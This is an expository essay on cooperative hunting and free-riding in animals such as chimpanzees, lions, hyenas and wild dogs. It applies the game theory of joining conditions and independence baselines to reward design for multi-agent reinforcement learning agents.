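# When joint action pays each learning agent: cooperative hunting and reward design in multi-agent reinforcement learning

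## Cooperative hunting, free-riding and agents that learn from reward

In cooperative hunting, two or more predators work together to pursue and capture prey. Lions, wolves, chimpanzees, dolphins, some hawks and a few fish do it, and biologists have long argued over why an animal joins in when it could hunt alone or leave the chase to others. Engineers now face a similar problem in multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL), where they train several agents at once by trial and error, and each agent adjusts its behaviour to increase a numerical reward. Whether the trained agents all work together or some collect reward while others do the work depends largely on how the designer distributes the reward.

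These cases are hard to tell apart by watching. Boesch and Boesch (1989), in *Hunting Behavior of Wild Chimpanzees in the Tai’ National Park*, followed chimpanzees in Ivory Coast as they hunted colobus monkeys high in the trees. In mid-1985 Snoopy, a young male, reached adult strength and began to press each hunt until it ended in a capture. The other hunters began waiting for him to restart stalled chases. Every hunt succeeded for six months, compared with 39% of hunts in the earlier period, and the success rate fell when Snoopy stopped taking part in February 1986.

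Snoopy may have lost more by cooperating than he gained, if the climbing and the risk of attack by adult monkeys outweighed his share of the meat. He may equally have been hunting for himself, with the others' gain incidental, if pressing on was the best way for a strong male to get meat. The animals that waited may have been free-riding, which means sharing in a benefit without contributing to the effort that produces it. More than one of these can be true of the same hunt, since a hunter who benefits from his own effort can still feed others that did nothing. We can't tell which are true from the animals' movements alone. We would also need to know how much effort and risk each animal took on, how much it ate, and what it would have got by doing something else.

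### Does taking part pay?

In by-product mutualism, each animal does what benefits itself regardless of what the others do, and the others benefit incidentally. Leimar and McNamara (2023), in *Game theory in biology*, give the example of an animal that joins a flock to lower its own risk of being eaten and thereby lowers its neighbours' risk. They quote an early description, "ordinary selfish behaviour incidentally benefiting neighbours", which comes from the biologist Mary Jane West-Eberhard in 1975. Jerram Brown named the idea in 1983.

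The main rival to mutualism as an explanation for cooperation between unrelated animals was reciprocity, in which animals keep track of favours given and received. In the late 1990s, the mathematician Mesterton-Gibbons set out with the biologist Lee Dugatkin to build a model that could distinguish the two. Mesterton-Gibbons noted that biologists had proposed many cases of reciprocity in nature but proved hardly any, and that without such a model virtually all of the proposed cases could equally be mutualism.

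A small calculation makes the condition exact. In *Social semantics*, West, Griffin and Gardner (2007) imagine two animals that can each make an effort, losing *x* and producing a benefit of 3*x* that the pair splits equally, whoever did the work. The first row below sets *x* at 2. The second row keeps *x* at 2 but halves the benefit.

| | Both join | Joins alone | Holds back while the other joins | Both hold back |
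|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each effort costs 2 and yields 6 | 4 each | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Each effort costs 2 and yields 3 | 1 each | −0.5 | 1.5 | 0 |

When an effort yields 6, an animal does better by joining, whatever the other does. It gets 4 rather than 3 if the other joins, and 1 rather than 0 if the other holds back. This is by-product mutualism. An animal that holds back while its partner works gets 3 to the partner's 1, but it would have got 4 by joining, so comparing the two animals does not show which choice is better. When an effort yields only 3, each animal does better by holding back, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both joined. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

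A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no player can gain by changing its own while the others keep theirs. In the first row both animals joining is the only one. In the second row the only one is both holding back, so an equilibrium can be bad for everybody in it. Leimar and McNamara give the version that biologists use for whole populations. Write *W*(*x*′, *x*\*) for the fitness of a rare mutant with strategy *x*′ among residents that all play *x*\*. Then *x*\* is a Nash equilibrium if

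*W*(*x*′, *x*\*) ≤ *W*(*x*\*, *x*\*) for every possible mutant *x*′.

An act is individually rational if no alternative would give the agent more reward, given what the others do. At a Nash equilibrium, every player's act meets this condition. In their model of hunting groups, Packer and Ruttan apply the same comparison to a hunter deciding whether to join.

In an experiment that Leimar and McNamara describe, pairs of blue jays did not learn to cooperate when the rewards formed a prisoner's dilemma, but did when cooperating brought a larger reward whatever the partner chose. This is direct evidence that animals learning from reward can learn to choose what rewards them individually and miss a joint gain. However, the task was artificial, and it is unclear how closely such tasks resemble anything the animals face in the wild.

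Definitions of cooperation and by-product vary across this literature. West and colleagues use "mutual benefit" for any behaviour that helps both actor and recipient, and reserve "altruism" for behaviour that reduces the number of offspring the actor has over its lifetime. They do not count a pure by-product as cooperation. For example, an elephant that produces dung helps a dung beetle, but natural selection did not favour the act for that effect. In *Cooperative hunting in chimpanzees*, Boesch, Boesch and Vigilant use "byproduct" for animals that live together for other reasons and happen to join in, even when they do not directly benefit. Under the definition used above, the actor does benefit, so a claim that a hunt "is by-product mutualism" means little unless the definition is specified.

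### Do the hunters adjust to one another?

The payoffs leave open how the animals behave once they have joined. For that, Boesch and Boesch proposed a scale of four levels:

- **Similarity:** hunters direct similar actions at the same prey, with no relation between them in time or space.
- **Synchrony:** hunters do similar things and try to time them to each other's actions.
- **Coordination:** hunters relate their similar actions in space as well as time, for instance by starting from different directions.
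- **Collaboration:** hunters do different, complementary things, such as driving the prey and blocking its escape.

They built the scale on behaviour because defining cooperation by increased success would make the same manoeuvre cooperative in a forest where it works and uncooperative in one where it fails. Designers of trained agents, however, usually care about success, so "coordination" needs a broader meaning here, in which agents adjust their actions to one another and the group therefore does better than the same agents acting independently. Synchrony, and certainly collaboration, can count as coordination in this sense if the adjustment improves the result.

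By-product mutualism concerns only whether an individual benefits from taking part, not how the participants coordinate. Arguments about group hunting often confuse the two, assuming that a coordinated hunt must involve sacrifice or that self-interested hunters don't coordinate. A chimpanzee that benefits from hunting regardless of what its companions do may benefit more if it watches where they climb and cuts off the other route. Leimar and McNamara describe two parents raising a brood as "coordinated by-product mutualism" because each invests in a joint project that benefits it and adjusts its effort to the other's.

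Joint action, in which two or more agents act toward the same outcome, can also occur without coordination. *Cooperative Hunting Roles Among Tai Chimpanzees* (Boesch, 2002) describes tests in which captive capuchin monkeys had to act together for a reward. Each monkey had learned the action by itself and repeated it so often that two sometimes did it at the same moment and succeeded. No monkey was seen waiting for a partner. A free-rider, meanwhile, may be very attentive to others. A bystander at Taï could watch a hunt, follow its movement from the ground and step in only when a monkey fell out of the trees. An observer could not tell how much such an animal contributes from how closely it adjusts to the hunters.

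According to Dinets (2017), showing that predators coordinate requires demonstrating that they take each other's positions or actions into account, and many writers apply "cooperative hunting" to groups whether or not anyone has demonstrated this. Laboratory work on one lionfish species, *Dendrochirus zebra*, described very sophisticated joint hunting, with fish swimming off to fetch a partner. *No evidence that lionfish Pterois miles coordinate and reciprocate during hunts* (2023) later reported the result in its title for another species. The two species may behave differently, so the newer work does not refute the older, but it does make lionfish an unreliable example of cooperative hunting.

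A higher level on the scale may not require a cleverer animal. Boesch holds that collaboration requires each hunter to consider the others' actions, but a review of mammalian carnivores, *Group hunting within the Carnivora*, found no evidence that it requires advanced cognition. The review found reports of behaviour that fits collaboration in over half the species said to hunt cooperatively, though this count is rough because the descriptions were often thin. In *A multidimensional framework for studying social predation strategies*, Lang and Farine object to ranking hunting strategies on any single scale. They compare wolves and lionfish, which are both classed as "cooperative hunters". Wolves live in stable packs, seem to hunt by shared rules of movement and divide the kill by rank. The lionfish in their comparison form temporary parties, signal with their fins, take turns at the front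 and each eat what they can. Lang and Farine score communication, role specialisation and food sharing separately, and a designer inspecting trained agents would benefit from separating at least those three.

### How several agents learn at once

Reinforcement learning is easiest to follow with a single agent. At each step the agent receives a description of its situation, the *state*: for a simulated predator, perhaps its own position and that of the prey. It takes an *action*, such as moving left. The simulation then moves on and returns a number, the *reward*, say 10 for a capture and −0.1 for each step spent running. The rule that turns states into actions is the agent's *policy*, nowadays often a neural network that gives each possible action a probability. Training runs this loop many thousands of times and shifts the policy toward actions that tended to bring more reward. Later rewards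 count as well, usually at a discount, so that the quantity to be raised is the expected value of

*r*₀ + *γr*₁ + *γ*²*r*₂ + …

where *r*₀ is the reward now, *r*₁ the reward one step later, and *γ* a number between 0 and 1.

When two agents learn in the same simulation, each is part of the other's environment. The reward for running at the prey from the left depends on whether the other agent is waiting on the right, and that agent's behavior keeps changing because it is learning too. An action that earned a reward of 10 early in training may earn nothing later, even when the agent's observation is the same.

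Agents that learn from reward may fail to learn a joint action even when it is individually rational. One reason is that a Nash equilibrium depends on what each player would receive if it alone switched actions, whereas a learner has only the rewards it has already collected. Suppose an agent hunting small prey alone receives a reward of 1, two agents that attack large prey together receive 5 each, and an agent that attacks large prey alone receives nothing. Both agents attacking the large prey is a Nash equilibrium, and so is both hunting small prey. Now suppose both agents have come to hunt small prey, and each independently tries the large prey in 5% of hunts. They will attack it together in one hunt in 400 on average. Each agent's average reward for trying the large prey is 0.05 × 5 = 0.25, well below the 1 it gets from small prey, so training makes these attempts even rarer. Attacking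 the large prey gives an agent a higher average reward only when its partner does so more than one time in five.

An agent may fail to learn a joint action even when its partner is ready to cooperate. If the partner will join any attack that has lasted ten steps, persisting that long is individually rational for the first agent. But if that agent always breaks off after three steps under its early policy, it never receives the reward that would teach it to persist. *Social dilemma in foraging behavior and evolution of cooperation by learning* (2023) notes that simulated agents often have difficulty getting from solitary to cooperative hunting. An agent can also learn the wrong behavior. For example, it may learn to stand still because it happened to be doing so when its group earned a reward.

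### Where the comparison with animals holds

Biologists' reasoning about payoffs applies almost unchanged to agents that learn from reward. Whether an individual gains by joining a hunt, given what the others do, is the same calculation for a chimpanzee and a program, and biologists have learned over decades how easily observers get it wrong. Some biologists already borrow from research on learning agents. Leimar and McNamara want game-theory models to include realistic mechanisms of behaviour, and point to models of dominance hierarchies and of cleaner fish that use something close to reinforcement learning. Other researchers have trained simulated predators, as in *Collaborative hunting in artificial agents with deep reinforcement learning* (2024).

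The processes that produce the behaviour differ. Natural selection changes how common genes are from one generation to the next, without any individual having to learn. Lifetime learning changes one animal through its own experience, and it can be slow. Male chimpanzees at Taï begin hunting monkeys at about ten years old and, by Boesch's account, need some twenty years of practice before they perform the harder roles reliably. Gradient training, the usual method for neural-network agents, computes how each of a policy's numerical parameters affects expected reward and adjusts them all slightly to increase it. It most resembles lifetime learning, but the designer can replay a hunt a million times and load one policy into every agent in the group. The designer also chooses the reward and can change it, whereas a field biologist has to estimate payoffs set by prey and terrain.

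Under natural selection, unlike learning from reward, costly help can evolve among kin with no return to the helper, because a gene can spread by making its bearer help relatives who carry copies of it. Kinship seems to explain little of the cooperation at Taï. Boesch and colleagues found no significant relationship, in either of two periods, between how often pairs of males hunted together and how closely related they were; males hunted more with others of similar rank. Only one of the 21 pairs they could test genetically stood out as likely half-siblings, so the data could hardly have revealed a preference for kin, but they also show few kin whom the males could have preferred. That makes Taï a better model for trained agents than a group of sisters would be. Two agents running identical copies of a network look like the closest possible relatives, yet under gradient training one agent's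 catch adds nothing to the other's reward unless the designer includes it.

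## Write down the payoffs: when does one more hunter gain by joining?

Packer and Ruttan (1988), in *The Evolution of Cooperative Hunting*, used game theory to work out when an animal in a group should hunt and when it should leave the hunting to its companions. They compared four strategies:

- A cooperator hunts whenever its group hunts.
- A cheater waits to see whether a companion attacks and, if one does, feeds on the kill afterwards. If all the animals present are cheaters, one of them, picked at random, hunts alone.
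- A scavenger never hunts and lives on what others catch.
- A solitary hunts alone and eats alone.

They looked for evolutionarily stable strategies, meaning strategies that a rare alternative cannot displace once almost every animal uses them. As an example, suppose two animals equally split prey worth *V*. Hunting lowers a hunter's payoff by *c*, and a hunt succeeds with probability *h*₁ if one animal hunts and *h*₂ if both do. Two cooperators each expect *h*₂*V*/2 − *c*. A cheater, which shares the prey without hunting, expects *h*₁*V*/2 when paired with a cooperator. Cooperation is therefore stable against cheating only if (*h*₂ − *h*₁)*V*/2 is greater than *c*.

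Cheaters are harder to displace. When two cheaters are paired, only one hunts each time, so each averages *h*₁*V*/2 − *c*/2 over many hunts. A cooperator among cheaters does all the hunting and averages *h*₁*V*/2 − *c*, which is always less. Cheating can therefore persist once it is common, even when two cooperators would each do better than two cheaters.

Whether a hunter gains by joining depends largely on how many prey a hunt yields. One large carcass can feed animals that did nothing to bring it down. If the prey is small, or the group attacks a herd and takes several animals, each hunter may keep what it catches, and an animal that waits may get nothing. Packer and Ruttan found cooperation harder to sustain when hunters shared a single large carcass. They found no advantage in cooperating for lions that took one animal per hunt, and they expected some members of larger groups to cheat.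 They also predicted more cooperation where a lone hunter seldom succeeds. To avoid being displaced by solitary hunters, cooperators needed a much higher payoff, which could come from meeting prey more often, catching more of it or spending less energy.

Packer and Ruttan then compared data from 28 field studies with two curves, one showing how often groups of each size should succeed if every member cooperated and the other if every member cheated. When all cheat, only one animal ever hunts, so a group of six succeeds no more often than one animal does. Much of the field data fell between the two curves. Success tended to rise with the first few hunters and then level off, or even decline. Success rates alone can't identify a cheater, because a curve in between could mean that some animals hunt while others wait, or that they all hunt half-heartedly or get in each other's way.

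Later studies of lions gave some support to the prediction about lone hunters. Stander (1992), in *Cooperative hunting in lions*, studied prides on the open plains of Etosha in Namibia, where lionesses hunted alone in only 1% of hunts and succeeded in 2.3% of those. By Packer and Ruttan's reasoning, these lions should rarely cheat, and every lioness present took part in all 486 group hunts that he analysed. But that result partly reflects his definitions, because a hunt counted only if all the lionesses stared alertly at the prey, and one that then stayed where she was still counted as a participant. Scheel and Packer (1991), in *Group hunting behaviour of lions*, did record lions holding back, more often when the prey was warthog, which seemed easier to catch, and less often when it was zebra or buffalo.

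### The joining condition

The two-animal comparison extends to a group of any size. Let *N* animals be present, all of which will eat, and let *H*(*n*) be the probability of a catch when *n* of them hunt. Suppose *n* − 1 animals are already hunting and one more is deciding whether to join. If it stays out, it expects *H*(*n* − 1)*V*/*N*. If it joins, it expects *H*(*n*)*V*/*N* − *c*. Joining pays when

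(*H*(*n*) − *H*(*n* − 1)) × *V*/*N* > *c*.

The difference in brackets is the marginal gain, the change in group success caused by one more participant. This gain is divided by *N* because the joiner bears all of its own cost but receives only its share of the extra food.

*N* stays the same on both sides because the animal eats whether or not it hunts. Living in a group and hunting with it are different choices. The interviewer in Reflections on Papers Past's *Revisiting Packer et al. 1990*, an interview with Craig Packer about his lion research, quotes a line from the original paper that makes this distinction. Packer says the work on group hunting dealt with the second choice, whether a lion already in a group makes the effort to hunt.

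The cost *c* has to include whatever the animal gives up by joining, as well as energy and the risk of injury. *Cultural transmission, competition for prey, and the evolution of cooperative hunting* (Borofsky, Feldman and Ram, 2022) models a predator that can catch small prey alone or look for a partner to take large prey, and that gets nothing if its partner turns out to be a solitary hunter. The chase itself has no cost, but a would-be cooperator risks losing the meal it could have had alone. That risk is enough to stop cooperative hunting from spreading when it is rare, unless predators copy one another and so end up in matching pairs. A designer who leaves the other rewards available in the simulation out of *c* will conclude too readily that joining is worthwhile.

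Biologists have more often measured the average return per head. *Raven scavenging favours group foraging in wolves* (Vucetich, Peterson and Waite, 2004) describes a common view that large carnivores are social because individuals get more by foraging together than alone, and reports that attempts to test it have caused considerable confusion. The average is the right quantity for an animal choosing between living in a group and living alone, but it can mislead about which animals will hunt once the group has formed.

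Suppose prey is worth 10 and hunting reduces an animal's payoff by 1. An animal that lives alone and succeeds in 10% of hunts expects 0.1 × 10 − 1 = 0. Two animals that hunt together, succeed in 25% of hunts and share the prey equally expect 0.25 × 10/2 − 1 = 0.25 each, so the average return is higher. But the second hunter raises the chance of success by only 0.15, which is worth 0.15 × 10/2 = 0.75 to it. That is less than the 1 it loses by hunting, so it does better by letting its partner hunt alone. If instead a lone animal succeeds in 40% of hunts and a pair in 65%, living as a pair lowers the average return from 3 to 2.25, but each member of the pair still gains by hunting, because its contribution is worth 0.25 × 10/2 = 1.25 to it.

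The group gains from another hunter when the marginal gain times *V* exceeds *c*, but the hunter gains only when that product exceeds *N* times *c*. Free-riding harms the group when the product falls between these two values, a range that widens as the group grows. With prey worth 10, a cost of 1 and ten animals present, each animal's share of a certain catch is worth 1. A hunter could therefore at best break even by joining, even if it turned certain failure into certain success.

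The same inequality explains the emphasis on low solo success. Success cannot exceed 100%, so a second hunter can gain by joining only if *H*(1) is below 1 − *Nc*/*V*, which is 80% in the two-animal example. Low solo success does not guarantee a gain, however. In the pair that went from 10% to 25%, the second hunter still lost by joining because the increase in success was too small.

### One reward rule and four games

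Designers of learning agents can make the same calculation before any training. Keep the prey at 10, the cost at 1 and the equal split, even with an animal that did nothing. This reward rule, under which agents divide the catch but each bears its own effort cost, can be named shared prey, private costs. With two agents there are four possible payoffs:

- both hunt, and each expects 5*h*₂ − 1;
- one hunts alone and expects 5*h*₁ − 1;
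- its idle partner expects 5*h*₁;
- both idle, and each gets 0.

The table applies these formulas to four kinds of prey, which differ only in how hard they are to catch.

| Success alone, together | Both hunt | Hunts while the other idles | Idles while the other hunts | Both idle | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3, 0.6 | 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0 | By-product mutualism |
| 0.1, 0.6 | 2 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | Stag hunt |
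| 0.5, 0.6 | 2 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 0 | Snowdrift game |
| 0.1, 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | Prisoner's dilemma |

In each row, an agent gains by joining a partner that hunts if *h*₂ − *h*₁ is above 0.2, and by hunting alone while its partner idles if *h*₁ is above 0.2. Both thresholds come from the joining condition, where *Nc*/*V* = 2 × 1/10 = 0.2.

If the success rate is 0.3 alone and 0.6 with a partner, an agent gains by hunting whatever its partner does. If the rates are 0.1 and 0.6, it gains by joining a hunter but loses by starting alone. This second case is a stag hunt, with one Nash equilibrium where both agents hunt and another where both idle. Hunting has the higher expected payoff only if the partner hunts more than a quarter of the time, so learning agents can get stuck idling even though both would do better by hunting.

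If one hunter succeeds at a rate of 0.5 and two at 0.6, the second hunter adds little. Each agent does better by hunting if its partner idles and by idling if its partner hunts, which makes this a snowdrift game. In one stable outcome, the same agent always does all the hunting. In another, each agent independently hunts with probability 3/4, so neither hunts about one time in sixteen.

The snowdrift row also shows that an agent can idle without lowering the pair's total. The pair earns 1.5 + 2.5 = 4 when one agent hunts and 2 + 2 = 4 when both do, because the second hunter adds 0.1 × 10 = 1 to the expected catch and uses the same amount in effort. The idler is free-riding, and the division may be unfair, but training it to hunt would not raise the total. In the prisoner's dilemma of the last row, mutual idling does lower the total, since two idlers get nothing and two hunters would get 0.25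 each.

A pair that meets neither threshold is in a prisoner's dilemma only if hunting together beats idling together, which requires *h*₂ above 0.2. If the pair succeeded in only 15% of its joint hunts, each agent would expect −0.25 from hunting together, so both would do better to idle. Designers who see every agent on a team idling should check whether *h*₂ is above 0.2 before they look for a conflict of interest.

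The reward rule is the same in every row. If a designer copies it from a task where agents worked together, the agents may all idle on harder prey, or half of them may idle on easier prey. Success rates can also shift during training as agents get better at hunting. Suppose a pair's joint success rate stays at 60% while each agent's solo success rate climbs from 10% to 50%. The agents begin in a stag hunt, enter by-product mutualism when solo success passes 20%, and move to a snowdrift game at 40%. A pair that hunted together halfway through training may therefore later include an idler, even under the same reward rule.

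Evolution can move animals between games in much the same way. *Evolutionary path from a prisoner's dilemma to a harmony game* (Király, Varga and Garay, 2026) models two predators that meet at a herd, where each either stalks or openly chases. Chasing takes twice as much off a predator's payoff as stalking does, but it raises the partner's chance of a kill. A predator that kills eats its fill, and an unsuccessful partner may eat what is left. In the paper's numerical example, prey size grows with the cube of predator size, while appetite grows only in proportion to predator size.

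In Király and colleagues' model, smaller predators eat everything they kill. Over part of that size range the game is a prisoner's dilemma, where both would do better if both chased but each does better by stalking. As the predators evolve to be larger, they start to leave food uneaten, and these leftovers make up for some of the loss from a failed chase. The game becomes a snowdrift game (they use its other name, hawk–dove), in which stalkers and chasers coexist. Once a single kill can feed two, chasing is the stable strategy and the conflict disappears, but only just. With the numbers they chose, chasing and stalking then have exactly the same payoff against a partner that chases, and chasing is strictly better only against a partner that stalks. They describe the model as a toy and the numbers as arbitrary, so it shows that such a path is possible but isn't evidence about whether lions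 took it.

### When a hunt needs several animals

With more than two hunters, the marginal gain can differ greatly from one joiner to the next. Boza and Számadó (2010), in *Beneficial laggards*, modelled group hunting as a threshold game, in which a hunt succeeds only if enough animals take part. They had in mind prey that hunters must surround, where some animals contribute mainly by filling a gap in the circle. An extra hunter changes the result only if it brings the group up to the threshold.

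Take five animals, prey worth 10 shared equally, and a hunt that needs three. Each animal's share is 2, and let the cost of hunting be 0.5. An animal gains by hunting only when exactly two of the other four hunt. If each of them hunts with probability *p*, the chance of that is 6*p*²(1 − *p*)², so hunting pays when

2 × 6*p*²(1 − *p*)² > 0.5,

which holds when *p* lies between about 0.29 and 0.71. Above 0.71, a third hunter is usually there already, so holding back pays and participation drifts down. Below 0.29, too few others turn up, and participation falls to nothing. The group can settle at 71%, with some animals idle in most hunts, or at zero. If the cost rises above 0.75, no value of *p* makes hunting worthwhile, and the stable mixture vanishes all at once.

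Boza and Számadó found this pattern in their equations and in simulations. Below a critical cost, stable mixtures of hunters and laggards survived, but a small increase past that cost ended cooperation. The share of hunters was highest when the hunt needed every member of the group. The pattern held when they replaced the sharp threshold with a fairly steep S-shaped curve, though hunts needing the whole group were more sensitive to its steepness. In a version where groups competed for territory but individuals within them did not compete, the average number of hunters settled at exactly the threshold. Groups with more hunters than they needed had no advantage. A team of agents facing a threshold may therefore be doing as well as it can with some members idle, but it also risks sudden collapse if the cost of effort rises slightly.

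### Boesch's two conditions

In *Cooperative hunting in wild chimpanzees* (1994), Boesch reduced the problem to two conditions. A hunter in a group must do better than it would by hunting alone, and better than a group member that lets the others hunt. The first condition concerns the average return, and the second is the joining condition, but allows for unequal shares.

If a solitary animal keeps its whole catch, the first condition in the two-hunter example is that *h*₂ must be more than twice *h*₁. Prey with rates of 0.5 and 0.6 falls well short, since a hunter expects 4 alone and 2 in the pair. The by-product mutualism row only breaks even. The prisoner's dilemma row meets the first condition but fails the second. Of the four, only the stag hunt meets both, and it exposes a limit of the reduction, because the two conditions show whether group hunting can last once it exists but not how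 it starts. For agents that cannot leave the team or hunt apart from it, the first condition hardly matters, and the second determines who works.

Dividing the kill unequally can meet the second condition without changing the prey. Suppose two hunters still split their catch equally, but a lone hunter keeps more than half and its idle partner gets the rest. The incentive to idle beside a hunter disappears once the hunter keeps more than 60% in the snowdrift row, or more than 75% in the prisoner's dilemma row. Even then, a lone hunter of the prisoner's dilemma prey expects to lose or at best break even, because its whole catch is worth an average of only 0.1 × 10 = 1 and hunting costs 1. Favouring hunters therefore turns that prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, in which no agent gains by idling beside a hunter but none has a reason to hunt first. By recording who ate, Boesch could measure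 whether real hunters at Taï get such a premium.

### What the calculation leaves out

Dominant animals can take what others catch. Boesch describes a group of baboons at Gilgil in Kenya whose main hunter was also the alpha male. They hunted regularly, and the others who joined in were content with scraps. When the alpha lost his rank, his successor stole all of the former alpha's catches. The former alpha stopped hunting, and soon the rest of the group did too. The share a hunter could expect to keep had fallen, which can end hunting even if the prey and the hunters' skill stay the same.

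Jarvey, Aminpour and Bohm (2022), in *The effects of social rank and payoff structure*, included social rank in a simulation loosely based on spotted hyenas. Evolving agents in groups of five chose between hunting small and large prey. Small prey was worth 5 points, and an agent hunting it alone succeeded half the time. Two or more agents hunting large prey also succeeded half the time, but a single agent succeeded only 5% of the time. Agents that did not hunt the large prey got none of it, so free-riding was impossible. With equal shares, nearly all agents hunted large prey, even when it was worth only 6 points per hunter on average. Group hunting fell as the shares became more unequal.

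Under the most unequal division, some hunters' leaving can make others leave too. Each hunter received 64% of what the hunter ranked just above it got. If all five hunted, the top agent's share of a successful hunt at the lower payoff was about 12 points and the bottom agent's about 2, and the lowest three each got less than the 5 they could have had from small prey. If those three leave, the remaining two divide 12 points into 7.3 and 4.7. The second agent then also does better alone, and if it leaves, the top agent has only a 5% chance of a successful hunt. A large average reward does not prevent this, because agents respond to their own shares.

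Low-ranking agents in the simulation still hunted in groups some of the time, and Jarvey and colleagues suggest kinship as one reason, since offspring appeared close to their parents. Relatedness gives weight to the partner's gain. In the prisoner's dilemma row, an animal that joins a hunting partner loses 0.25 and raises the partner's payoff by 0.75, so joining is worthwhile if it values the partner's gain at more than a third of its own. Full siblings share half their genes by descent, which puts them above that threshold. But an animal that hunts while its partner idles loses 0.5 to give the partner 0.5, and a weight of one half does not offset that loss. A sibling therefore does best to hunt when its partner hunts and idle when its partner idles, which makes the game between siblings a stag hunt.

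The payoffs above also describe a single hunt, but animals in a stable group hunt together repeatedly. Two partners in the prisoner's dilemma could each hunt for as long as the other does and stop for good after one refusal. Idling then earns 0.5 once and nothing afterwards. If *w* is the chance of another hunt together, continuing to hunt earns 0.25/(1 − *w*) in total, which is more than 0.5 when *w* is above one half. If the animals know which hunt is the last, this cooperation fails, because neither has a reason to join that hunt, and so neither has a reason to join the one before it. The animals also need to remember who refused, and Boesch and colleagues cite observations that most species seem largely unable to keep track of past exchanges. Trained agents need this memory too. An agent whose policy depends only on the current positions of predators and prey cannot respond to a partner's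 past refusal.

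## Compare group success with independent action: wild dogs and lions

To apply the joining condition, we need the success rate for each number of hunters. Biologists usually find that the rate rises with the number, but a rise doesn't show that the hunters help one another. In the Serengeti, George Schaller recorded 37 kills in 249 hunts by lone lions (15%) and 82 kills in 273 hunts by groups (30%). *Prey depletion and the effect of group size on cooperative hunting* (Creel, Goodheart and colleagues, 2026) lists this among the cases where cooperative hunting raised success. But two lions that ignored each other would together succeed nearly twice as often as one, because they would make two attempts.

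The independence baseline is the success a group would have if each member hunted as well as it does alone and ignored the others. Only success above that level needs a further explanation, such as hunters adjusting to one another.

### Two ways to calculate the baseline

Suppose each hunter catches prey with probability *h*. If *n* hunters attack a single animal, the group fails only when every one of them fails, which happens with probability (1 − *h*)ⁿ. The chance of a kill is therefore

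1 − (1 − *h*)ⁿ.

This can be called the at-least-one baseline. If the prey is a herd and each hunter can take its own animal, several kills can come from one hunt, and the expected number is

*n* × *h*.

This is the additive baseline. The table gives both for a solo rate of 15.5%, the rate for the wild dogs described below.

| Hunters | Chance of at least one kill | Expected number of kills |
|---|---|---|
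| 1 | 15.5% | 0.155 |
| 2 | 28.6% | 0.310 |
| 3 | 39.7% | 0.465 |
| 4 | 49.0% | 0.620 |
| 5 | 56.9% | 0.775 |
| 6 | 63.6% | 0.930 |

The chance of at least one kill and the expected number of kills are close for a pair of independent hunters but far apart for six. For five, the chance of at least one kill is 57%, and the expected number is 0.775. Five hunters that catch a single animal in 65% of hunts therefore do better than independent hunters would, but an observer who expected 0.775 would conclude that they got in each other's way. The opposite mistake is to count every kill five hunters make in a herd and compare the average with 57%, which would make independent hunters seem to be cooperating. The right baseline depends on how the observer scores the hunt. If a herd hunt counts only as a success or a failure, the at-least-one baseline applies even though several kills were possible.

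At the solo rate of Schaller's lions, two independent hunters would succeed in 27.5% of hunts and three in 38%. Unless most of his groups were pairs, their 30% success rate is no better than that of independent hunters and may be worse. Spotted hyenas hunting wildebeest calves in the Ngorongoro Crater provide stronger evidence of cooperation. Creel and colleagues cite success rates of 15% for lone hyenas and 74% for groups, and it would take nine independent hyenas to reach 74%. In the Kalahari, hyenas hunting gemsbok and wildebeest succeeded equally often at every group size. Groups there did worse than the same number of independent hunters would, as they would if only one animal in each group really hunted.

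Both formulas treat all hunters and all hunts as alike, and averaging can distort the at-least-one baseline in either direction. Two agents with solo rates of 50% and 10% should succeed together in 1 − 0.5 × 0.9 = 55% of hunts, but putting their average of 30% into the formula gives 51%. If both agents instead catch slow prey half the time and fast prey 10% of the time, and meet the two equally often, independent pairs would catch 75% of the slow prey and 19% of the fast, or 47% overall. The average solo rate is still 30%, so the formula still gives 51%, and a designer who saw 47% would wrongly conclude that the agents were interfering with each other. It is safer to use each agent's own rate, calculate a baseline for each kind of prey, and average at the end. The additive baseline has neither problem, because expected kills add up.

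A pair can beat the baseline even when each agent would do better by idling. The prisoner's dilemma prey in the table of four games is an example, with success rates of 10% alone and 25% together against a baseline of 19%. Each agent can also gain by hunting when the two ignore each other. With a solo rate of 30%, an independent pair succeeds 51% of the time, so the second hunter adds 21 points, just over the 20 it needed in that example.

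### Wild dogs that hunt side by side

African wild dogs are famous for running prey down together over many kilometres, a reputation based largely on observations from the open plains of East Africa. In *Additive opportunistic capture explains group hunting benefits in African wild dogs*, Hubel, Myatt and colleagues (2016) studied a pack in the mixed woodland of northern Botswana, where people can rarely watch a hunt. They fitted all six adults with collars that combined satellite positioning with motion sensors and recorded a running dog's position five times a second.

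Over several months in 2012, the dogs made 1,119 chases, defined as runs that reached a gallop. The average chase lasted about a minute and covered about 450 metres. If a dog then stayed within 50 metres of where the chase ended for at least five minutes, Hubel and colleagues assumed it was eating and counted a kill. By that measure, each dog killed in 15.5% of its chases. For chases by several dogs at once, four of the researchers watched animations of the tracks, and three had to agree before they scored a kill.

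A dog's own kill rate did not rise detectably when other dogs ran at the same time. The group's rate rose with the number of dogs running, but no more than the additive baseline. The tracks showed no sign of roles. In 40% of the chases by three or more dogs, most or all of them scattered in different directions. In the rest, several ran the same general way, but none clearly blocked or drove the prey. The great majority of runs did not end with all the dogs in one place. When five dogs took part, all five were running together for only about a third of the chase. The dominant male and female started and joined the fewest group chases. The female was heavily pregnant for part of the study, and dominant dogs usually eat first at a kill, so the others may have had more reason to arrive early.

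The comparison with the baseline is weaker than it looks, because Hubel and colleagues define the group score in two ways. Their methods section counts a group chase as a success if at least one dog kills, while the caption to their graph gives the score as kills per chase, which can exceed one. The additive baseline fits only the caption's definition. If they counted successes, five dogs could have beaten the at-least-one baseline by 15 percentage points and still fallen short of the additive baseline of 0.775. The data are also sparsest for the largest groups, where the two baselines differ most. The researchers had only 24 instances of five dogs running together and five of all six, and none of the chases by all six succeeded.

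The flat individual rate is better evidence of independence, although a test across so few group sizes could easily miss a moderate rise. The study also followed only one pack in one habitat. The collars recorded nothing about the prey, so two dogs heading off the same impala from different sides might look unrelated on a map, and in three months of following the dogs, the researchers saw only one kill from start to finish. Collared dogs in 13 other packs travelled similar distances each day, which suggests that the pack's movements were typical. But only one or a few dogs in each of those packs wore collars, so the researchers couldn't check whether they hunted as independently.

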